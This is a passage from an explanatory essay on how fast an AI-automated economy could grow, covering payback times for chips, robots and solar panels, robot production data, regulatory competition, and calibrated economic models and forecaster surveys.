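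The result also depends on what an hour of work is worth, which would fall as machine labour became plentiful.

| Value of an hour's work | Payback time at today's chip price | Payback time if the factories must pay for themselves equally fast |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12.5 days | 3 months |
| $10 | 4 months | 11 months |
| $1 | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |

These figures are rough. Much of an H100's price is Nvidia's markup, which would not have to rise with the cost of factories. But TSMC's balance sheet leaves out its suppliers' factories. Cheap machine labour would also make chips cheaper to produce, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. The benchmark is good evidence that the first investors would have a strong reason to build, but much weaker evidence of how fast chips could multiply later.

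### Robots

Shulman says an industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and thinks that, with good enough control software, it could replace several factory workers. If it replaced three people who cost $60,000 a year each, it would pay for itself in three to seven months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account of his work, Binder assumes a $30,000 humanoid robot that does a person's job around the clock. If its work were worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

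Rapid doubling would raise these prices too, because robot factories and their suppliers would have less time to recover their costs. Cheap labour would have a larger effect. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robots and computers could eventually do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage. If competition cut the price of an hour's work to that level, $2.40, Binder's robot would need 17 months to earn $30,000, and only the earliest owners would have earned that much in six weeks.

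### Solar panels

For solar power, Shulman measures payback in energy instead of money. The best panels take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and thin-film panels in equatorial deserts take about two thirds of a year. A fall in wages does not directly change these figures.

Estimates of the energy payback time for solar panels spread the energy used to build the factory over five or ten years of panel production. If production has to double within a year, far more of that energy counts against the first year's output, so the payback time is longer. Shulman expects better technology to make up for this. Solar panels cost around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and cost about $1 per watt now, and he thinks another tenfold improvement would cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

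However, a lower price doesn't necessarily mean lower energy use. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Most of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from panels that use less material. Cheap labour would help, since robots could keep replacing thin panels that wear out quickly.

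### Duckweed and other living things

Shulman's fastest examples come from biology. Cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, both powered by sunlight. Fruit flies, which have moving bodies and small nervous systems, can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. These times include everything the organism needs to reproduce, and they don't depend on wages.

Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly. Human populations grow by only about 4 percent a year even in very good conditions, and an industrial economy is more complicated than any animal. Shulman agreed that the pattern is real but thought scarce food explains much of it. With unlimited feed, chickens bred for meat grow larger than wild adults in six weeks. People also spend years learning, whereas a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has another computer.

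This answers part of the objection, but duckweed floats in the water and nutrients it needs, while a factory may need ore from another continent. Binder adds that algae cannot generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances. As with energy efficiency, biology shows what is possible but not how soon factories could match it.

### Copying the whole industrial economy

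Benchmarks for single machines leave out the steel, glass, roads and machine tools needed to produce them. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tries to include all of these by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others.

Binder starts with tables from 2017 that divide the economy into about 400 industries. He adds data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out, and replaces all workers in the model with robots and computers. Using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann, he then calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest if they reinvested everything they produced. He assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, and he measures growth in physical output, which he does not convert into GDP.

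The table shows the doubling time in months as he adds each cost to the ones above it.

| Costs included | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment only | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
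| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

He thinks an automated economy would fall between the last two columns. It would double every 9 to 14 months if everything were reinvested. Consumption slows growth more than any other factor in the table. Output in the bottom row grows 26 to 77 percent a year, so even the slowest case comes close to explosive growth.

The result does not depend much on the price of robots. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in about two years with plants running as they do now. But the best estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction, and Binder accepts that a thousandfold higher cost would slow growth greatly.

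The tables can also hide narrow bottlenecks, because they measure average spending in each industry. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could be such a bottleneck, since the industry is very complex, has long lead times and may not be able to expand quickly however much money it gets. Binder replied that chip factories would be a small part of the total and that companies could make up for long lead times by building more of them, but he said he had not looked into it in detail and might have missed a problem inside a larger industry. The reader's concern seems reasonable for the first few doublings, because a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

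Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. Construction makes up about 5 percent of US output and machinery about 1 percent, compared with 20 and 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. He estimates that after full automation, electricity generation would double in about four years (19 percent growth a year) and double again in another two (41 percent a year). Even on his assumptions, then, power supply would take several years to reach an explosive growth rate.

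### How cheap labour would change factories

Today's factories use expensive, durable machines to save on wages. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what companies would build if labour cost almost nothing and the economy doubled every year. A machine that lasts 30 years would be a bad investment, because by the end of its life the economy would be a billion times as large and one old machine would hardly matter. Companies would do better to build cheap equipment that wears out sooner.

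If labour were free, some older production methods would become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needs much less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder finds that the fastest rate at which the US economy could copy itself with free labour has more than halved since 1947. He estimates that the economy could double in four to eight months if it used the best method from any period, improved management and removed offices and other things that only human workers need.

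He is much more confident about the offices than about the rest. The benefit of short-lived equipment depends on engineering that nobody has worked out part by part, and estimates of how easily labour replaces machinery are based on small changes in wages, not a fall of more than 90 percent.

### Estimates of doubling in weeks

With existing technology, power supply would limit growth more than any other industry. In an economy powered by today's solar panels, electricity generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, compared with less than a month for steel and for machine tools. Binder therefore designs a solar power system that can be copied as quickly as possible. Its panels last one year instead of 25 and use very little material, but they need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

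In an economy growing at rate r, the average machine is only 1/r old, so the energy that built it has had little time to pay off. Binder's calculation comes down to

1/r = T + r × M

T is what the payback time would be if factories took no energy to build, and M measures how much energy they do take. For a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres, T is 10.4 days and M is 154 when time is measured in days. Power supply could then double every 13 days, or every 16 days with delays included. If building factories took no energy, it would double every 7 days.

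This is faster than Shulman's figure of one month, but it covers only power supply. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to multiply because they have longer supply chains, and he has no similar estimate for them. Nobody has yet built the solar power system in the calculation. The calculation makes Shulman's figure more plausible for energy, but it doesn't show that the rest of the economy could grow as fast.

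Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill present a case for doubling times of a week in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI directs human workers in the first, and machines copy themselves without human labour in the second. The third relies on atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects while controlling where individual atoms go.

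| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | automated economy | 9 to 14 months | methods of 2017 |
| Binder | automated economy | 4 to 8 months | best existing or older methods |
| Shulman | energy supply | about 1 month | solar power about ten times better than today's |
| Binder | power supply | 9 to 23 days | short-lived solar panels |
| Davidson and MacAskill | physical economy | as little as a week | may include atomically precise manufacturing |

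Estimates of shorter doubling times rely more on technology that does not exist yet. An economy that doubles every year would mostly need robots that can do human work, which is already a large assumption. One that doubles every week would have to mine, transport and assemble as much in seven days as it had in its entire history.

### Where robots stand in 2026

The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025.

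| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly, but from a very low level. The robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. If production kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 64,000 in 2026. The number of robot arms, which do much of the work in car and electronics factories, is growing far more slowly.

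Some robots are already cheap. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and four-legged robots start at about $1,600. Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. The first part of Binder's series estimates that humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the $30,000 cost in his calculations depends on mass production.

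Robots' limited abilities are a bigger problem than their price. Binder reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These are real advances, but a robot can replace a worker only if it runs for long periods without needing someone to rescue it. Sales figures are little guide to this reliability. Binder argues that the hardware is good enough, since people have used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. This is fairly strong evidence that better control software would make robots much more useful, but weaker evidence that they could run all day for years without frequent repairs.

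### Scaling up robot production

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume that people still run the factories and that robots do not yet help build more robots. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten million robots working around the clock at human speed would do as much work as about 44 million full-time employees.

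The scarcest component is the reducer, a precise gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into the slower, stronger movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current supply would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough.

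Assembling humanoid robots would take relatively few people. By one estimate, making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Existing plants are far smaller. The American company Agility Robotics' factory makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and its stated target is 10,000.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects the path from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion reliable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Even this slower timeline implies rapid growth. Starting from 16,000 humanoids a year, production would have to double about every 10 months to reach 100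 million a year within a decade, or every 15 months to reach a billion in 20 years. The two forecasters disagree more about when capable robots will exist and how long the early stages will take than about how fast production could grow after that.

### How fast industries have grown before

Denain and Rivière also collected cases in which a war suddenly increased demand.

| Product | Yearly growth in production before | Yearly growth after |
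|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 25% | 180% |
| US tanks, Second World War | 157% | 347% |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 32% | 91% |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 0% | 365% |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 0% | 70% |

Production of complicated goods can therefore double in well under a year. But wartime governments took factories, workers and materials away from other uses, and the American economy as a whole grew far more slowly than its production of tanks. An industrial explosion would need almost every important industry to expand at once.

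When Shulman cited Tesla and Amazon, which grew by 30 to 50 percent a year, Wiblin raised a similar objection, that fast-growing companies can hire trained people and buy equipment from the rest of the economy. Shulman answered that Tesla had to build its own factories and came to use a large share of the world's batteries, so its suppliers had to grow too. He also thinks that companies often expand slowly because they fear building too much. Several chip makers went bankrupt after demand fell, which has made the survivors cautious. High and dependable demand would reduce that fear, but it would not shorten the time needed to install and test the machines.

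China has the best record of building quickly. Tesla's factory in Shanghai began trial production eight months after construction started, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months possible for new Chinese robot factories. Similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more, though converting an existing car plant there can take six to ten months. Chinese manufacturers of solar panels and electric-car batteries expanded by investing heavily and accepting low profits. They are now doing the same with robot parts, often in places where suppliers and customers are close together.

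Chip plants, mines and power grids tend to take longer to build than car factories. After construction, a chip plant needs a long period of testing before enough of its chips work. Mines and grid connections often have to wait for permits, and large grid transformers have order backlogs of several years. Binder leaves permits and backlogs out of his fastest estimates because he is interested in how long the physical work takes. That is reasonable for a calculation of what is possible, but real projects would probably be slower, especially in the first few years.

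### Running out of materials

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment for the same output over the first several doublings. Mining is only about 1 percent of the economy's output, so this would hardly affect growth.

Oil is a more serious problem, because quadrupling the economy with today's methods would largely exhaust the reserves. Using solar or nuclear power instead, at the costs expected for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 months. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agrees with a reader that this is too little, so the doubling time with solar power is probably longer.

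His short-lived solar panels would run into other shortages. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about five times the world's present energy use, and tin at about 50 times. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and other designs might not need caesium. But at one doubling a year, they would have less than three years to find an alternative before the first shortages. Shortages therefore seem more likely to slow growth temporarily than to stop it early.

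### Permits and competition between states

In New York and San Francisco, restrictions on building have raised house prices to several times the cost of construction. People who oppose an apartment block might well oppose a robot factory, especially if the number of factories doubled every year.

Slow permits would hold back growth less than a limit on the number of factories. If a permit takes two years but the government grants it reliably, companies can apply two years ahead and lose little once growth is under way. A delay after construction has started does more harm because the materials sit unused. In Binder's calculations, a two-year delay for all buildings lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. If a government allows only a fixed number of factories, growth stops when the country reaches that number.

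Shulman expects opposition to give way once a permissive country, such as the United Arab Emirates, starts to pull ahead. He says nuclear power never created that competitive pressure, partly because France could not send its cheap electricity around the world. But a country full of robot factories could export machines and expand into the oceans or space. AI would also provide cheap lawyers to handle the paperwork.

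In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable and that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. At that rate, a two-year head start means four times the production, including weapons. He makes the same argument about competition between American states, where a ban in one would move the factories to its neighbour. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have an advantage, and that one of them could come out ahead industrially even if a rival reached human-level AI first. One plausible reason is that such governments can overrule local opposition more easily.

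The argument is convincing about permanent bans but less so about delays. A small permissive country would need advanced chips and machine tools from abroad, and the United States and its partners already restrict exports of AI chips. Only one company supplies the most advanced chip-printing machines, so a few governments could hold many others back for years. Binder replies that they would have to keep doing so forever, while each would always stand to gain by lifting the restrictions.

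Governments would also have little time to respond. Shulman compares growth at full speed to the entire Industrial Revolution happening in one term of office, as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in charge today. He thinks even people who favour fast growth might want to slow it down, but each country would hesitate for fear that its rivals would not slow down too.

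## What calibrated models of AI and the economy produce

Binder's and Shulman's figures describe how fast a fully automated economy could grow once it existed. Economists use calibrated models to estimate GDP in particular years before that point. These are sets of equations whose numbers come from data, earlier studies or, where there are neither, the modeller's judgement. The user makes assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task and how readily investors pay for new machines. The model then uses those assumptions to calculate GDP over time.

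### The same formula with two results

The simplest of these models is a single multiplication. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain in total factor productivity over ten years as

gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. The profitable share is the part of those tasks where using AI would be profitable. The cost saving is the average cut in labour costs where firms use AI. The labour share is the part of those tasks' value that goes to workers. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping made up 1 percent of GDP and became a quarter cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.25 percent.

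In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into this formula and get a result ten times as high. The comparison in the table comes from the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
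| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

The two estimates differ moderately on each of three inputs, and these differences multiply into a large one. They differ most on the exposed share. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP.

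Both profitable shares come from research on computer vision, which found that, at the prices of the time, American firms would save money by using AI in only 23 percent of the tasks where it could help. Aghion and Bunel point out that keeping the share at 23 percent for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as they had in recent years, the share rises to about 50 percent.

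The cost savings come from a few experiments published in 2023. Acemoglu averages a study of professional writing and one of customer service. Aghion and Bunel add a study that found a 56 percent gain for programmers, which Acemoglu left out because it tested one narrowly defined task. The averages suggest that Acemoglu used the customer-service study's first-month gain of 14 percent, while Aghion and Bunel used the gain of about 25 percent measured a few months later.

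Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about falling costs. Their estimate of the share of work exposed to AI is less well supported, and it raises their result the most. The lowest inputs they consider reasonable together give a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year, and the highest give 1.24. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Its estimate of 0.15 points a year is much closer to Acemoglu's.

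GDP can rise by more than productivity because firms also invest in new equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* cites Acemoglu's estimate of a 1.1 to 1.6 percent rise in GDP over ten years.

Aghion and Bunel check their result against history. Electricity raised European productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and computers raised American productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points around the year 2000. Electricity took about thirty years to have this effect, because factories at first kept a layout built around one central drive shaft. In both cases productivity growth slowed once firms had adopted the technology, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same of AI unless it also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

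This formula cannot produce explosive growth with any inputs, so a low result from it is not evidence against explosive growth. Even if AI could do every task, every firm used it and labour costs fell to zero, the gain would equal the labour share, 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year over ten years. Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, so it should not be applied to a case like this.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

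Korinek and colleagues published a much more detailed model of the US economy in September 2026. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and everyone else, from electricians to cooks. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers.

Each task in the model, such as reviewing contracts, consists of many instances, such as reviewing one particular contract. AI can help a worker with an instance or do it alone, in which case the work passes from labour to capital. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.5), so bottlenecks are strong. People who lose cognitive jobs look for both cognitive and non-cognitive work, but find it harder to get non-cognitive jobs. The model tracks hiring, layoffs and unemployment month by month.

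Three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ in what they assume for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
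| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 15.4 percent growth rate applies only to the final year. The scenarios hardly differ until the end of 2027, because AI's reach and use both follow S-shaped curves. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 49 percent higher at the start of 2030 than in 2024, an average growth rate of 6.9 percent a year.

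Almost all the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital. Wages are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations than they would be without AI and 34 percent higher in other occupations, where workers have become scarce. Total income from work barely changes. Capable robots could undo the gains for manual workers, but the model has no robots. Korinek and colleagues give the omission of robots as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

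### How much depends on the supply of capital

When AI takes over a task, investors have to fund the chips and data centres that do the work. The model represents how readily they do so with an elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in what investors earn from renting it out. If the elasticity is zero, investors build nothing extra however much they could earn, and if it is infinite, they build as much as firms want at today's return.

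Korinek and colleagues use a value of 3. They say this is higher than five years of saving at past rates would justify, but they expect investors worldwide to finance data centres, which take only a year or two to build. They also calculate results for three other values.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
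| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

The figures again compare 2030 with an economy without AI. Scarce capital halves the GDP gain in the extreme scenario. It also determines whether the average worker gains or loses, because when machines are scarce their owners can charge more for them. AI raises GDP in every case in the table, but it raises wages only in some.

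How quickly wages adjust matters even more for office workers. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts immediately, their wages fall by 42 percent and few are unemployed. If pay adjusts very slowly, their wages end up 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them are unemployed. GDP is 29 to 37 percent higher than without AI in all these cases.

### How to read the Anthropic scenarios

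Korinek and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The extreme scenario means only that growth would reach 15 percent by 2030 if AI performed 30 percent of all task instances, more than doubled productivity on them and created no new tasks for people.

The model estimates what might follow economically if AI became that capable, but it does not explain how AI would become so. Faster research in the model produces ideas that make workers more productive, but it does not improve the AI. Korinek and colleagues say any gains from AI improving itself are hard-coded into the assumed productivity gain. The model therefore offers no evidence about whether AI will improve itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a website where people can enter their own assumptions, describes self-improving AI as a likely requirement for the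 extreme scenario.

Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if people believe that AI will matter a great deal. The estimate of how many tasks AI affects today also comes from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. The equations and inputs are public. Anthropic had 18 outside economists, including Acemoglu, comment on a draft, but did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. The company's interests could most easily affect the choice of scenarios, which readers can change.

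The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They did not ask about GDP, but estimated it by running the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 percent. People's answers varied widely. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

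### GATE: automation that pays for more automation

The user of the Anthropic model chooses the path that AI's abilities follow, while in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, those abilities depend on how much people invest.

Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and software. Together these determine effective compute, the amount of computation available after adjusting for better software. Some of it trains new AI systems. As training gets larger, the share of tasks that AI can do rises like this:

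f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C/C₀) / Δ

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, f₀ is the share at the start, C is the effective compute used in training, and C₀ is the amount at which further automation begins. Δ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between C₀ and full automation. If Δ were 5, each tenfold increase would automate another fifth of the tasks that AI could not do at the start.

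The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". The model calculates their number by dividing the compute available for a task by the amount needed to match one person. Digital workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Labour gradually becomes an input that can be accumulated, which is the condition for explosive growth in the theory described earlier.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. They were surprised that growth rose so much before full automation.

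The ceiling on output explains how this is possible. At GATE's default σ of about 0.6, with 30 percent of tasks automated and all human workers doing the remaining 70 percent, even unlimited digital workers could raise the effective amount of labour to only 2.5 times today's. But an economy that grew 2.5-fold in five years would grow by 20 percent a year.

The default settings also produce growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tested three additional frictions together:

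- AI developers receive only a small part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will never go beyond 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI never find other work.

With all three frictions, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The last friction is deliberately harsher than anything likely to happen. These results are fairly good evidence that ordinary frictions delay explosive growth in GATE but do not prevent it. They do not test the assumptions that all versions of GATE share.

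The most important of these assumptions is that more computing power can automate any task. GATE treats cognitive and manual work the same way. With enough training compute, AI can automate bricklaying as well as writing software, and chips do the work because the model contains no robots. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge criticism of this assumption and of the model's lack of any delay while firms adopt new tools. They also list omitted factors that would make growth faster, such as productivity improvements that don't come from AI doing more work.

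GATE's investment results are further reason for doubt. In the default version, a planner who knows exactly how AI will develop chooses investment to make people as well off as possible over time. This planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output and 50 times the cost of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project announced by OpenAI. Even with cautious investors who receive little of the benefit, investment would have been about 15 percent of world output.

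Potlogea and Ho offer two explanations: either the world invests far too little in AI, or investors see something that the model leaves out. They lean towards the first but accept that they cannot identify the cause. The second seems at least as likely, because slow adoption and the need for robots and physical construction all reduce the return on AI investment, and GATE leaves out slow adoption and robots. Whatever the reason, investment drives everything else in GATE, so its dates deserve little trust. GATE is more informative about how growth changes as automation spreads.

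### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme scenarios for 2025 to 2045, neither of which is a prediction. In Tool World, specialised AI systems help people work. In Agent World, AI agents can copy themselves and perform tasks unsupervised at least as well as people.

Many inputs are uncertain, so Sytsma runs the model many times with randomly chosen values, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, but the median difference is 2.6 points. The average is higher because growth is extremely fast in a minority of runs.

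These runs affect the size of the economy even more. Sytsma reports that Agent World's GDP is about 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045. If Tool World grew by 2 percent a year, 3.8 extra points a year for 20 years would make Agent World only about 2.1 times as large, and 2.6 extra points would make it 1.7 times as large. The reported ratio is most likely higher because it is an average across runs, some of which produce economies thousands of times larger. If so, the ratio in a typical run is much smaller than 3.6.

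Fast runs differ from slow ones mainly in how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much of the economy's investment goes into computing. The gap in annual growth reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045 in runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. Partial automation of research adds much less, consistent with the theory of weak links, in which automating the last part of the work matters most.

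Sytsma also estimates that if people chose tools over agents, advantages outside the model, such as safety or a fairer distribution of income, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth. But this estimate assumes that people can make agents safe and introduce them without major disruption, so it applies only if caution turns out to be unnecessary.

### Where the differences come from

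| Model | Work automated | Horizon | Deciding assumption | Highest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of the economy's tasks | 10 years | AI gets no cheaper to use | adds 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% of the economy's tasks | 10 years | 60% of tasks are exposed | adds 0.68 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | about half of cognitive work, no physical work | to 2030 | AI's reach, use and gain per task in 2030 | 15.4% a year |
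| Epoch AI, default | eventually all work, without modelling robots | open-ended, from 2025 | computing power can automate any task | over 30% a year |
| Epoch AI, added frictions | the same | the same | the same, with cautious investors | 12% at 40% automation, explosive near full automation |
| Sytsma, Agent World | tasks of all kinds, including research | 2025 to 2045 | number of agents per unit of computing power | at least 25 points above Tool World |

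Much of this spread comes from the inputs modellers choose. The Anthropic model shows this most clearly, because its productivity results are close to those of Acemoglu's formula, which multiplies the inputs. For the extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 14.4 percent, where 0.8 is the productivity gain expressed as a logarithm. The full model, with its equations for wages, hiring and unemployment, gives 13.4 percent. For the modest scenario, the formula gives 0.72 percent and the full model gives 0.7 percent.

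The extreme scenario raises GDP about 20 times as much as the modest one. This matches the difference in their assumptions about reach, use and gain per task, which are 2.5, 3 and 2.7 times as high and multiply to about 20. The model's own contribution is to show that investment in new machines more than doubles the effect of a productivity gain on GDP, and that who benefits may depend on how fast capital and wages adjust.

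The difference between 15 percent growth and over 30 percent comes mostly from automating physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave physical work out and stop at 2030, while GATE includes the automation of all tasks. In GATE, growth passes 30 percent a year only after AI does 50 to 70 percent of tasks. By Epoch AI's own earlier count, people can do only 34 percent of tasks remotely. On those figures, automating digital work alone could bring growth above 20 percent for a time, but not above 30 percent.

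Potlogea and Ho point out that they could keep adding bottlenecks until GATE's growth rates looked reasonable, but they would then be choosing the answer themselves. A skeptic who picks low inputs because high ones give results that seem absurd is also choosing the answer. A model can show that someone's beliefs about AI are inconsistent with their beliefs about growth, but not which beliefs to give up.

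The models are most useful for turning a dispute about growth into one about measurable quantities. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it in about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI took part in 1.4 percent of all work. On the curves they assume, that share would reach about 2 percent by the end of 2027 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. The starting figure is uncertain because it combines data on the use of one company's AI with a rough adjustment to a survey in which 18 percent of firms reported using AI. A change over time measured in the same way would therefore be more informative than any single reading.

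## What economists, AI researchers and forecasters expect

In a calibrated model, the user chooses how capable AI becomes, whereas surveys record what people expect. In the most detailed survey so far, economists expect growth to stay close to its recent rate. Even if AI and robots surpass people at most tasks, the typical economist expects growth of only 3 to 4 percent a year.

### Three futures for 2030

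Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 colleagues ran the survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026. They used answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked for AI companies, and the rest for think tanks and research institutes. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

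Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
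- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

AI counted as having an ability only if it could use that ability as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how widely firms would use it.

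On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent, and the public 18 percent. The table shows each group's median forecasts of annual US GDP growth, in percent.

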